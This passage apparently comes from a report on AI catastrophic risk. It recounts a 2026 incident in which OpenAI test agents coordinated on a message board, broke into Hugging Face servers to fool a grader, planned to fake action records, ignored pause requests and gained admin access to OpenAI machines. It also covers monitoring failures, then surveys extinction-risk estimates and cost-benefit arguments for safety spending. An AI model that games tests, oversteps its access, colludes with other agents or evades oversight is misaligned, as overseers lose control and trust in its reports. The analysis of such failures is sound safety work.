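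OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. On 8 July one of them concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help on an internal system that other agents could read. About 1,200 agents eventually used this system as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, handed over their notes when they were running out of time, and took assignments from a few coordinators. From 11 to 13 July about 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

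The agents' apparent motive was to cheat on the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a marker would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They were looking for information at Hugging Face that would help them fool the marker. METR used AI systems to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 aimed to get access to the marker or information about it, and 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. This broader interest looks like a small case of the resource-gathering that Bostrom predicted.

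Other behaviour fits his theory less well. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which a machine that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do. But many of them believed they had already spoiled their chances and had little to lose.

The effort was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, and the agents could have passed immediately by submitting it.

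OpenAI didn't notice the attack while it was happening. Agents had first left messages for one another during training on 12 May, and later that month an internal team saw the messages and forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. On 4 July the agents' activity disabled the internal system they were using. Security staff closed one route and rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the messages, but the leaders of that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI restarted its tests, and the agents soon built a new message board.

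Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It reported the attack to the police and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity only on 19 July, more than two months after the first message. The same day, agents gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and admitted its role the next day.

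OpenAI then stopped the ExploitGym runs and locked away the model that had done most of the damage. It also paused reinforcement learning training on the latest models it intended to release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. A month later, Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that the company had paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July.

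### A contained warning or weak control

OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot", and there is a good case that it was a warning and that people contained it. The tests ran without many of the protections on OpenAI's public products. The company says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously. The agents also offered little resistance at the end. METR quotes three that lost access, and they either waited or considered telling the others. On this reading, companies know what went wrong and can prevent a repeat with safeguards they already have.

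Stuart Russell sees the same events as evidence that control is already weak. He told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were happening, and stressed that the agents had returned to take over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. OpenAI's repair in early July had failed within days. The attack also ended partly by luck. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process stopped them, but it doesn't know which. The attack had lost most of its force by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

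METR searched all its transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which one did. Some agents thought that reporting wasn't their task, and others posted their concerns on the message board.

Both readings are partly right, because correcting an AI requires people to notice a problem and then stop it. People at OpenAI and Hugging Face could stop the agents once they knew what was happening, but noticing was the weak step. OpenAI's proposed remedy depends on models continuing to reason openly. METR found that the agents did not try to disguise their written reasoning, even while they planned to fake records of their actions. A model that learned to disguise its reasoning would be much harder to catch. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the breach to improve its monitoring, so the monitoring's success on these transcripts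 may overstate how well it would catch a different kind of misconduct.

The inquiry also tested the hope that trustworthy AI will monitor the rest. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more text than people could read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made the inquiry possible, but METR found that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was examining, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. LeCun's proposal that good AIs could take down bad ones would require more reliable AIs than this one.

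Besides the July incident, METR has documented dozens of others across the major AI companies. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had admitted in an internal investigation to at least 80 cases of agents acting out of bounds. Volný's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that OpenAI disputes the allegations and that its spokesman objected that the state had singled it out for risks the whole industry faces. Counts like these are hard to interpret because they mix serious cases with trivial ones. They would also rise even if the models stayed the same, because companies now run more agents and look harder for misconduct.

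Amodei thinks the next version could be far worse. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes his September warning that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with "a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. The July agents lost their access when people revoked it. Amodei's warning is only a forecast, but if stronger agents did keep coming back after people removed them, that would strongly support the pessimists' view.

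Detection times would also be informative. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. If companies caught the next few incidents within hours, even with stronger agents, the optimists could reasonably say that correction was keeping up. Companies could stage unannounced drills to produce such evidence without waiting for an accident.

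### Many systems, or many copies of one

A fault in one AI system matters less if no single system is powerful enough to overwhelm the others. Pessimists worry that one system will gain a decisive lead, while Kurzweil is reassured that billions of people have AI.

So far the lead has not been secure. Earlier in the year, an Anthropic model held the record on ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games that Astra did so well on, with 1.5%. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to match the capabilities of its July agents soon. If OpenAI is right, a monopoly is less likely, but many more people could cause a similar breach, by accident or on purpose, because anyone can download and run an open-source model.

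However, it makes more sense to think of the 700 agents in the July attack as two systems, because about 95% were copies of one internal model and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. The two systems also worked together, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and ran the code.

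Separate systems could therefore work together against people's wishes without any of them gaining a decisive lead, as Carlsmith allowed. But agents in the July group also interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause. They had the same owner and the same kind of task, so their cooperation is only weak evidence of whether agents from rival companies would cooperate. An experiment could test that by giving agents from several companies conflicting jobs and a way to communicate.

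### AI that builds AI

Faster AI-driven research concentrates power only if some companies speed up more than others, in which case a company could gain a lasting lead. Suppose a rival is three months behind. If only the leader doubles its pace, it makes two years' worth of progress at the old rate in one year, and the gap grows to fifteen months' worth. If both double their pace, the gap stays at three months' worth, which the rival can now cover in six weeks.

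The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. In at least 90% of the work, Claude either led the task or did large parts of it under close direction. It did none of the work with full autonomy.

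IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report, explains how the company produced these numbers. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how each kind was done, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. A model that overrates its own contribution would inflate the result. The boundary between levels could also make the change look faster than it was, because a modest improvement can push many tasks over it at about the same time.

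Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If AI made 90% of the work ten times faster, research would go only 5.3 times as fast, because the remaining tenth would take up more than half the time. This principle, known as Amdahl's law, explains why research can be highly automated with only a moderate speed-up, such as METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

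The lack of full autonomy is only limited reassurance. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* criticised an earlier Anthropic argument, about models up to Claude Opus 4.6, for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI takes it over completely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says public benchmark scores can't reveal how much AI is speeding up its own development, though it reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of published results on one benchmark in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later.

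It is even harder to judge whether one company is pulling ahead. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes Anthropic as one of several companies pursuing AI that improves itself, which suggests that they will share the gains to some extent. But if automation can rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, a rival six months behind might have almost none. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds the existing evidence insufficient to forecast where automated research leads, and warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Nearly all the useful information is what companies choose to release. To compare companies, outsiders would need the same measurements from every leading one, and would need to check the ratings themselves.

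Anthropic also reported that in one week of July, about 6% of its computing for AI research and development went to safety. Among research that AI carried out, the share was about 12%. These figures probably understate the safety effort, since safety research usually needs less computing than training a new model.

The time people have to check the work may matter more. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Reviewers slow the research down, but they are among the people best placed to notice when an AI system has done something it shouldn't. A company that cut back on review could move ahead of more careful rivals, but it would be less likely to catch faults in the AI systems it was using to build the next ones.

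## How likely a catastrophe is and why the estimates do not converge

The incidents of 2026 show how today's AI systems fail, but nobody can use them to calculate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, because it has never done so. Estimates therefore rely on people's judgment, and those collected by several organisations range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

### What AI researchers answer

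AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. The first survey asked about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median probability of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example.

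In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,321 researchers more directly how probable it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no deadline. The median answer was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A few very high answers can pull the mean far above the median. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%.

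AI Impacts repeated the question in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on a Hungarian news site. The rise of about two points in the mean is a better guide to how much opinion changed than the doubling of the median. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a few changed answers can move the median from one to the other. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. If the share had been 49%, the median would have been below 10%.

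The researchers' expectations about timing have changed more. In 2016 they thought machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By the end of 2024 that date had moved to 2042.

### Experts and superforecasters

People who build AI are not necessarily good at predicting its effects. In 2022 the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to compare experts with superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. Participants estimated the chance of several disasters by 2100 and tried to persuade one another.

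Mandel (2023) summarises the results in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among 32 AI experts and 0.38%, about an eighth as high, among 89 superforecasters. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves more than the superforecasters did, so their knowledge of AI had not led them to similar estimates.

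The tournament took place before ChatGPT came out, and both groups underestimated AI's progress. In 2025 the institute checked the short-range forecasts and found that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' systems did so that July. This is a reason to distrust low estimates of extinction risk that depend on slow progress. It doesn't show that the high estimates were right, because the institute found no clear link between a person's accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimate of extinction risk.

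The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progressed slowly and remained an assistant to human workers, and a 10% chance if AI matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. For the period up to 2030, the estimates were 0.08% and 1% respectively.

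| Who answered, and when | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
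| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | The same | 10% |

The two 10% figures in the table are not directly comparable. The deaths of a tenth of humanity would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. The AI Impacts question includes a future in which everyone survives but machines hold all the power, while the panel's question does not.

### Personal estimates in 2026

Most of the estimates in the news are individual opinions. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% didn't seem unreasonable to him,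 according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*.

Others gave much higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of these statements and notes that they rest on different assumptions. Irving, for example, gave no deadline. Paul Christiano, another well-known alignment researcher, gave no number but wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

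These people know the systems well, and several of them have a financial interest in the companies' success, which makes their alarm more striking. But none of these figures is a measurement. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, endorses a complaint that Hubinger's number came from nowhere. That is a little harsh, since a person can have good reasons for thinking a risk is large without being able to derive a figure. But nobody could say why Hubinger's figure should be 10% instead of 4% or 25%, and to that extent the complaint is fair.

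### Eight weeks of argument

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people disagree about AI risk only because they haven't heard the other side's arguments. It brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the two groups exchanged readings and arguments, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 might change someone's mind. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

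At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The participants could summarise the other side's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

Different expectations about the next few years explain little of the gap between optimists and pessimists. Of the questions considered, the most useful was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap.

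The two groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of very bad outcomes. The sceptics put the risk from AI at 30% and the worried group at 40%. The sceptics evidently thought advanced AI could be dangerous, but they expected it to take longer to become powerful and people to have more time to respond. They also wanted strong evidence before giving up the assumption that the world changes slowly. The worried group thought this assumption was a poor guide because superintelligence would be so unlike anything before it.

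The institute chose these twenty-two people because they disagreed, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. They also met before AI agents had broken into any servers. But the result makes it hard to believe that better debate alone would bring the estimates together.

### Nothing to count

A reference class is a set of similar cases used to estimate a probability, such as the houses in a fire insurer's records. Mandel describes the risk from general AI as an extreme case of the reference class problem, because nothing resembles it closely enough, so people rely on loose analogies.

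People's estimates of how likely a catastrophe is depend largely on the analogy they choose. Those who think of general AI as one more technology start close to zero, because thousands of technologies have come into use and none has ended humanity. The starting estimate is much higher for those who think of it as the arrival of a more intelligent species, because many animal species died out after humans reached their habitats. Both groups can then adjust for how AI differs from their examples, but they have no record from which to judge how far to adjust.

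Events are unlikely to settle the disagreement either. Nobody would be left to compare the forecasts if humanity died out, and survival would be only weak evidence that the risk had been low. Ten years of survival would favour a forecast of zero risk for that period over a forecast of 10% by a ratio of only 10 to 9.

### Who has to prove what

In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, criticized predictions of doom on the grounds that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they resemble religious ones. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, questioned a common scenario in which an AI system designs a virus that kills everyone. He compared making such a virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one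 misplaced piece ruins the whole model. Soares said in the same report that everyone dying is the most likely outcome.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, also argue that people who are sure AI will transform society, for better or worse, need a strong argument. Such people must assume a lot about how technology develops over the long term, and knowing how current systems work doesn't make someone an expert on that.

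Khlaaf and Xing are right to demand details from anyone who says that extinction is likely. But a burden of proof is a rule for deciding whether to accept a claim. A court that acquits a defendant because the prosecution hasn't proved his guilt doesn't conclude that the chance of his guilt is zero. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 0.1% is also claiming a 99.9% chance that things will go well, and that claim is no easier to test than Hubinger's. And Xing's objection concerns only one route to extinction.

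People place the burden of proof differently depending on how bad they think a mistake would be. Drug regulators make the manufacturer show that a medicine is safe, whereas most governments let a software company release a program unless someone shows that it does harm. Neither rule is an estimate of how likely harm is, but someone used to the first may find a 5% risk alarming, while someone used to the second may dismiss it as unproven.

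### Who gets asked

The estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard almost the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. People who attend an event about extinction are probably more worried than most.

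People also select themselves into professions. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against relying on surveys of safety researchers at AI companies. People who already fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety. In the same way, most philosophers who specialise in religion believe in God, but that doesn't show that most philosophers do. The bias can run the other way among researchers who build AI, since someone who thought it would kill everyone might choose a different career.

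AI Impacts has tried to avoid this by inviting everyone who published at certain venues. For the latest survey it wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% replied. Of those who answered, 51% gave a risk of 10% or more. Among everyone invited, the share could be anywhere from about 5% to about 95%, depending on how the others would have answered. Neither extreme is plausible, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the steps it takes against this kind of bias, but the low response rate leaves some doubt. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

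The closest agreement so far comes from language models. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 of them, and the median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the models are probably reproducing what people have written, including published surveys. Their agreement therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence, though someone who asked several chatbots might well conclude that experts had reached a consensus.

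### How the question is worded

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of its questions were asked from the point of view of people who already believed in the danger. Some asked respondents to assume that machines would surpass humans at every task, which a sceptic may regard as the main point in dispute.

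Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when researchers in another survey were asked an open question about what worried them most about AI, only 3% named a threat to human existence. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can put the risk of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

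AI Impacts' own results are inconsistent, which is more troubling. In 2023 it asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and asked others how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control AI. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely, but the median estimate was 5% for the first and 10% for the second. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

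The questions about timing produced a still larger gap. In the latest survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. But when AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. Since the researchers' answers moved by 56 years when the wording changed, their views about what happens afterwards can't be very firm.

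Definitions of catastrophe differ just as much. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, and some hurricanes have cost more than that.

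Deadlines can also change in retelling. The Los Angeles Times gave the deadline for Hubinger's estimate as "within the next decade" in its article but "this decade" in the summary above it. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 1% a year. The same 10% chance by the end of 2030 would require more than twice that annual risk.

### Hinton's explanation

Hinton once suggested that optimists and pessimists differ in disposition rather than in what they know about the technology. He said his own worry came from being "mildly depressed", according to Fisher and Severini. If he is right, more evidence would do little to make the estimates converge.

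In a summary of its 2023 survey, AI Impacts reported that high hopes and serious fears about AI usually occur in the same person. Of the researchers surveyed, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. These answers do not fit a simple division between cheerful people who see only benefits and gloomy people who see only dangers.

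The institute's 2026 panel provides a better test, because each expert answered for both slow and rapid progress. The median estimate for 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Because the same experts answered both times, expectations about the speed of progress can produce a fivefold difference without any difference in temperament. This supports Fisher and Severini, who trace disagreement about AI's power to different assumptions about how technology changes.

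However, disagreement about speed mainly explains why sceptics differ from everyone else. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both expect AI to become enormously powerful, so speed can't account for most of the distance between them. Temperament might account for some of it. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a lower risk of extinction than the relevant experts did, by a factor of seven for nuclear weapons and eight for AI. That could reflect temperament, but also a general habit of expecting things to go on as before, or the tendency of people who fear a danger to become experts on it.

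Yudkowsky and Soares fit poorly with Hinton's remark linking people's estimates to their general optimism, since they are enthusiastic about most other technologies. Hinton fits poorly too. He is mildly depressed, yet in 2026 he found reasonable the same 10% that the median AI researcher had given. A proper test of the remark would measure people's general optimism and see how well it predicted their estimates. Even a strong link would explain only why people hold their views, not whether those views are correct.

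### Near zero and near certainty

The correct estimate needn't lie halfway between two mistaken ones, so wide disagreement among informed people is a poor reason to pick a number in the middle. People give 10% so often partly because it is a round number. The highest and lowest estimates are easier to assess, because anyone who gives one has to be very sure of something.

The sceptics put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by then can agree only if they are also about 99.8% sure that humanity would get through its arrival safely. Nobody has evidence to justify such confidence, especially after a year in which a leading company took more than a week to notice that its own agents were attacking another firm. Someone could also reach the sceptics' figure by being nearly certain that superintelligence won't arrive this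 century. But forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress, and the sceptics' own estimate of 30% over a thousand years suggests that their low figure for this century depended largely on timing.

At the other end, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the risk at 99.9%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). That leaves a combined chance of one in 1,000 for all the ways things could go well. Superintelligence might be much harder to build than expected, governments might stop its development after a serious accident, or alignment might turn out to be manageable. Yampolskiy would have to show that there is almost no chance of any of these happening. The most detailed case for a very high risk, by Yudkowsky and Soares, depends on developers having hardly any influence over a system's goals, and the evidence so far is too mixed to establish that.

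An estimate of 2% or 20% needs less support than one near 0% or 100%, because it doesn't require ruling out either outcome. But it isn't a measurement, and the difference between 2% and 20% could greatly change how much governments should spend or give up to reduce the risk.

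## Why a small probability of catastrophe can be enough

A government doesn't need to know whether the risk from AI is 2% or 20% to decide on a precaution. It only needs to know whether the risk is high enough to justify the cost, and for a cheap precaution 2% may be far more than enough. The argument for acting on a small probability has four premises:

1. The probability that general AI will cause an existential catastrophe is not negligible.
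2. The loss would be vast and irreversible.
3. Some measures would lower the probability.
4. Those measures cost less than the expected loss they would remove.

If all four are true, people should take the measures. This holds even if catastrophe is unlikely, so someone who expects general AI to go well can accept the conclusion.

### What removing a 1% risk is worth

The premises amount to a test. A measure is worth taking if

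p × e × L > C

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, e is the fraction of that probability the measure removes, L is the size of the loss and C is the cost of the measure. Suppose a town has a 2% chance of a flood that would do $50 million of damage, and a wall would halve that chance. The wall removes an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $50 million, or $500,000. The town should build it for $400,000 but not for $600,000.

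To apply the test to extinction, we need a price for lives. Governments use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay for small reductions in risk, not from what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use about that figure.

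Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies this figure to AI. Jones, an economist at Stanford, calculates that removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than America's annual GDP per head of about $85,000.

No realistic measure would remove the whole risk, but one that removed a fifth of it would be worth $20,000 per person. That is $1,000 a year over twenty years, or a little over 1% of GDP per head.

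We can also use the test to find the level of risk below which a measure stops being worthwhile. Suppose the United States spent 0.1% of GDP, about $30 billion a year, for twenty years. That would cost each person $85 a year, or $1,700 in total. If the spending removed a fifth of the risk, it would break even at a probability of $1,700 ÷ (0.2 × $10 million), which is 0.085%, or just under 1 in 1,000.

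Even people who doubt the danger have given estimates above that. The sceptics who spent eight weeks arguing with worried forecasters in 2023 ended with a median of 0.12%, and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 0.38%. But those estimates cover the period to 2100. If the spending affected only the risk during its own twenty years, and the risk were the same every year, the relevant figure would be just under 0.1% for the superforecasters and about 0.03% for the sceptics. The spending would then narrowly pass the test on the superforecasters' estimate and fail it on the sceptics'. The sceptics also expected powerful AI to arrive late, so their figure for the next twenty years would probably be lower still.

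So no single probability is negligible for every purpose. A 0.05% risk is too small to justify spending $1,700 per person to reduce it by a fifth, but it would justify spending $500.

The calculation is conservative in some ways. It counts only American lives, although the same spending would help protect everyone else, and it gives no weight to future generations. It also values lives at an ordinary government price. These choices keep the loss finite, so the calculation avoids Pascal's mugging, in which an unlimited loss seems to justify any sacrifice, however improbable the loss is.

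In another way it may be too generous. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk would not necessarily pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 risk, because she may not have $100,000. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, and nobody knows how well it applies to much larger ones.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same reasoning to several dangers. They start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Ord's figure for AI alone, spread evenly over the century, is also about 1% a decade.

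That figure and Jones's 1% both rest on the kind of judgment that produces such varied forecasts, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But Shulman and Thornley make the good political point that a voter can support more spending on preventing catastrophes without accepting any unusual moral theory, because governments already use cost-benefit analysis to set policy.

### Jones's model

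A government can use the simple test to accept or reject a measure, but it also has to decide how much to spend, and each extra dollar will probably achieve less than the one before. Jones built a model to find where to stop. In it, a typical American faces a single risk of extinction several years from now. Until then, she divides her income between consumption and reducing the risk. Spending more to reduce it leaves her less to consume now but makes her more likely to live out the rest of her life. She should stop when another dollar of consumption is worth as much to her as the extra chance of survival that dollar would buy.

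| Input | Baseline | Range tried |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable part that one full year of GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

Under the baseline values, the risk is 1%, and half of it remains however much people spend. Spending a year's GDP would halve the other half, lowering the total to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%.

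Jones finds that the best level of spending in this case is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. The best level falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk.

Nobody knows the correct inputs, so Jones also ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, without counting future generations. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

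These results are hard to reconcile with the simple test. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. Removing the entire 1% risk is worth $100,000, and this spending removes a third of it, which is worth about $33,000. The model in the March 2025 version of the paper compares the benefit of ten years of spending with the sacrifice of one year's consumption, which seems to explain the discrepancy.

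If we count the full cost, the first dollar spent would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety at Jones's baseline values, so it would be best to spend nothing. The figures from the random runs would also be too high. His finding that at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios is therefore much less secure than it looks.

The underlying argument still holds, but it depends heavily on how well the spending works. The table uses the earlier example of spending 0.1% of GDP a year for twenty years, and shows how high the risk must be for the spending to break even.

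| Share of the risk the spending removes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.085% |
| 2% | 0.85% |
| 0.7% (implied by Jones's baseline) | 2.5% |
| 0.2% | 8.5% |

If the spending removes a fifth of the risk, it is worthwhile on nearly anyone's estimate. If it is only as effective as in Jones's baseline, it is worthwhile at the 10% risk that the median AI researcher gave, but not at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. Someone who is sure the risk is real can still reject a programme because it would achieve too little.

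Jones's baseline may underestimate how much the first few billion dollars would achieve. It implies that the cheapest precautions are hardly more effective per dollar than the next ones, whereas in most fields a few cheap measures provide much of the benefit. In slides from August 2025, Jones concluded more modestly that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, is easy to justify. Over ten years that would cost each American about $2,800. With a 1% risk, the spending would be worthwhile if it removed at least 3% of that risk, which is a much easier standard to meet than removing a fifth.

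### The comparison with Covid

Jones also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back their economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large. If losing 4% of GDP was reasonable in response to Covid-19, it seems strange to spend almost nothing on reducing the risk from AI.

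Jones is cautious about this comparison because the pandemic was fairly short and few people think that society chose the 4% carefully. In 2020, he and two colleagues calculated that people should be willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. By that calculation, the 4% loss was well worth it if it prevented even a modest share of the deaths.

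The risks from the pandemic and from AI also differ in ways that matter for policy. During the pandemic, people could see others dying and knew that staying at home would lower their own chance of infection. Someone who gives $1,000 to AI safety barely changes her own chance of survival unless millions of others give too. So people's behaviour in 2020 doesn't show that they would voluntarily pay for AI safety, even if it would be worth the money for them collectively.

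The same problem affects AI companies, because each one puts everybody at risk but bears only a small part of the potential loss. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research.

### Flint's argument from few premises

The arithmetic starts from a probability of AI catastrophe, which critics often say depends on contentious theories about what machines will want. Alex Flint tried to avoid such theories in *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021). He does not assume that AI systems will have goals or improve suddenly, or that one of them will come to dominate.

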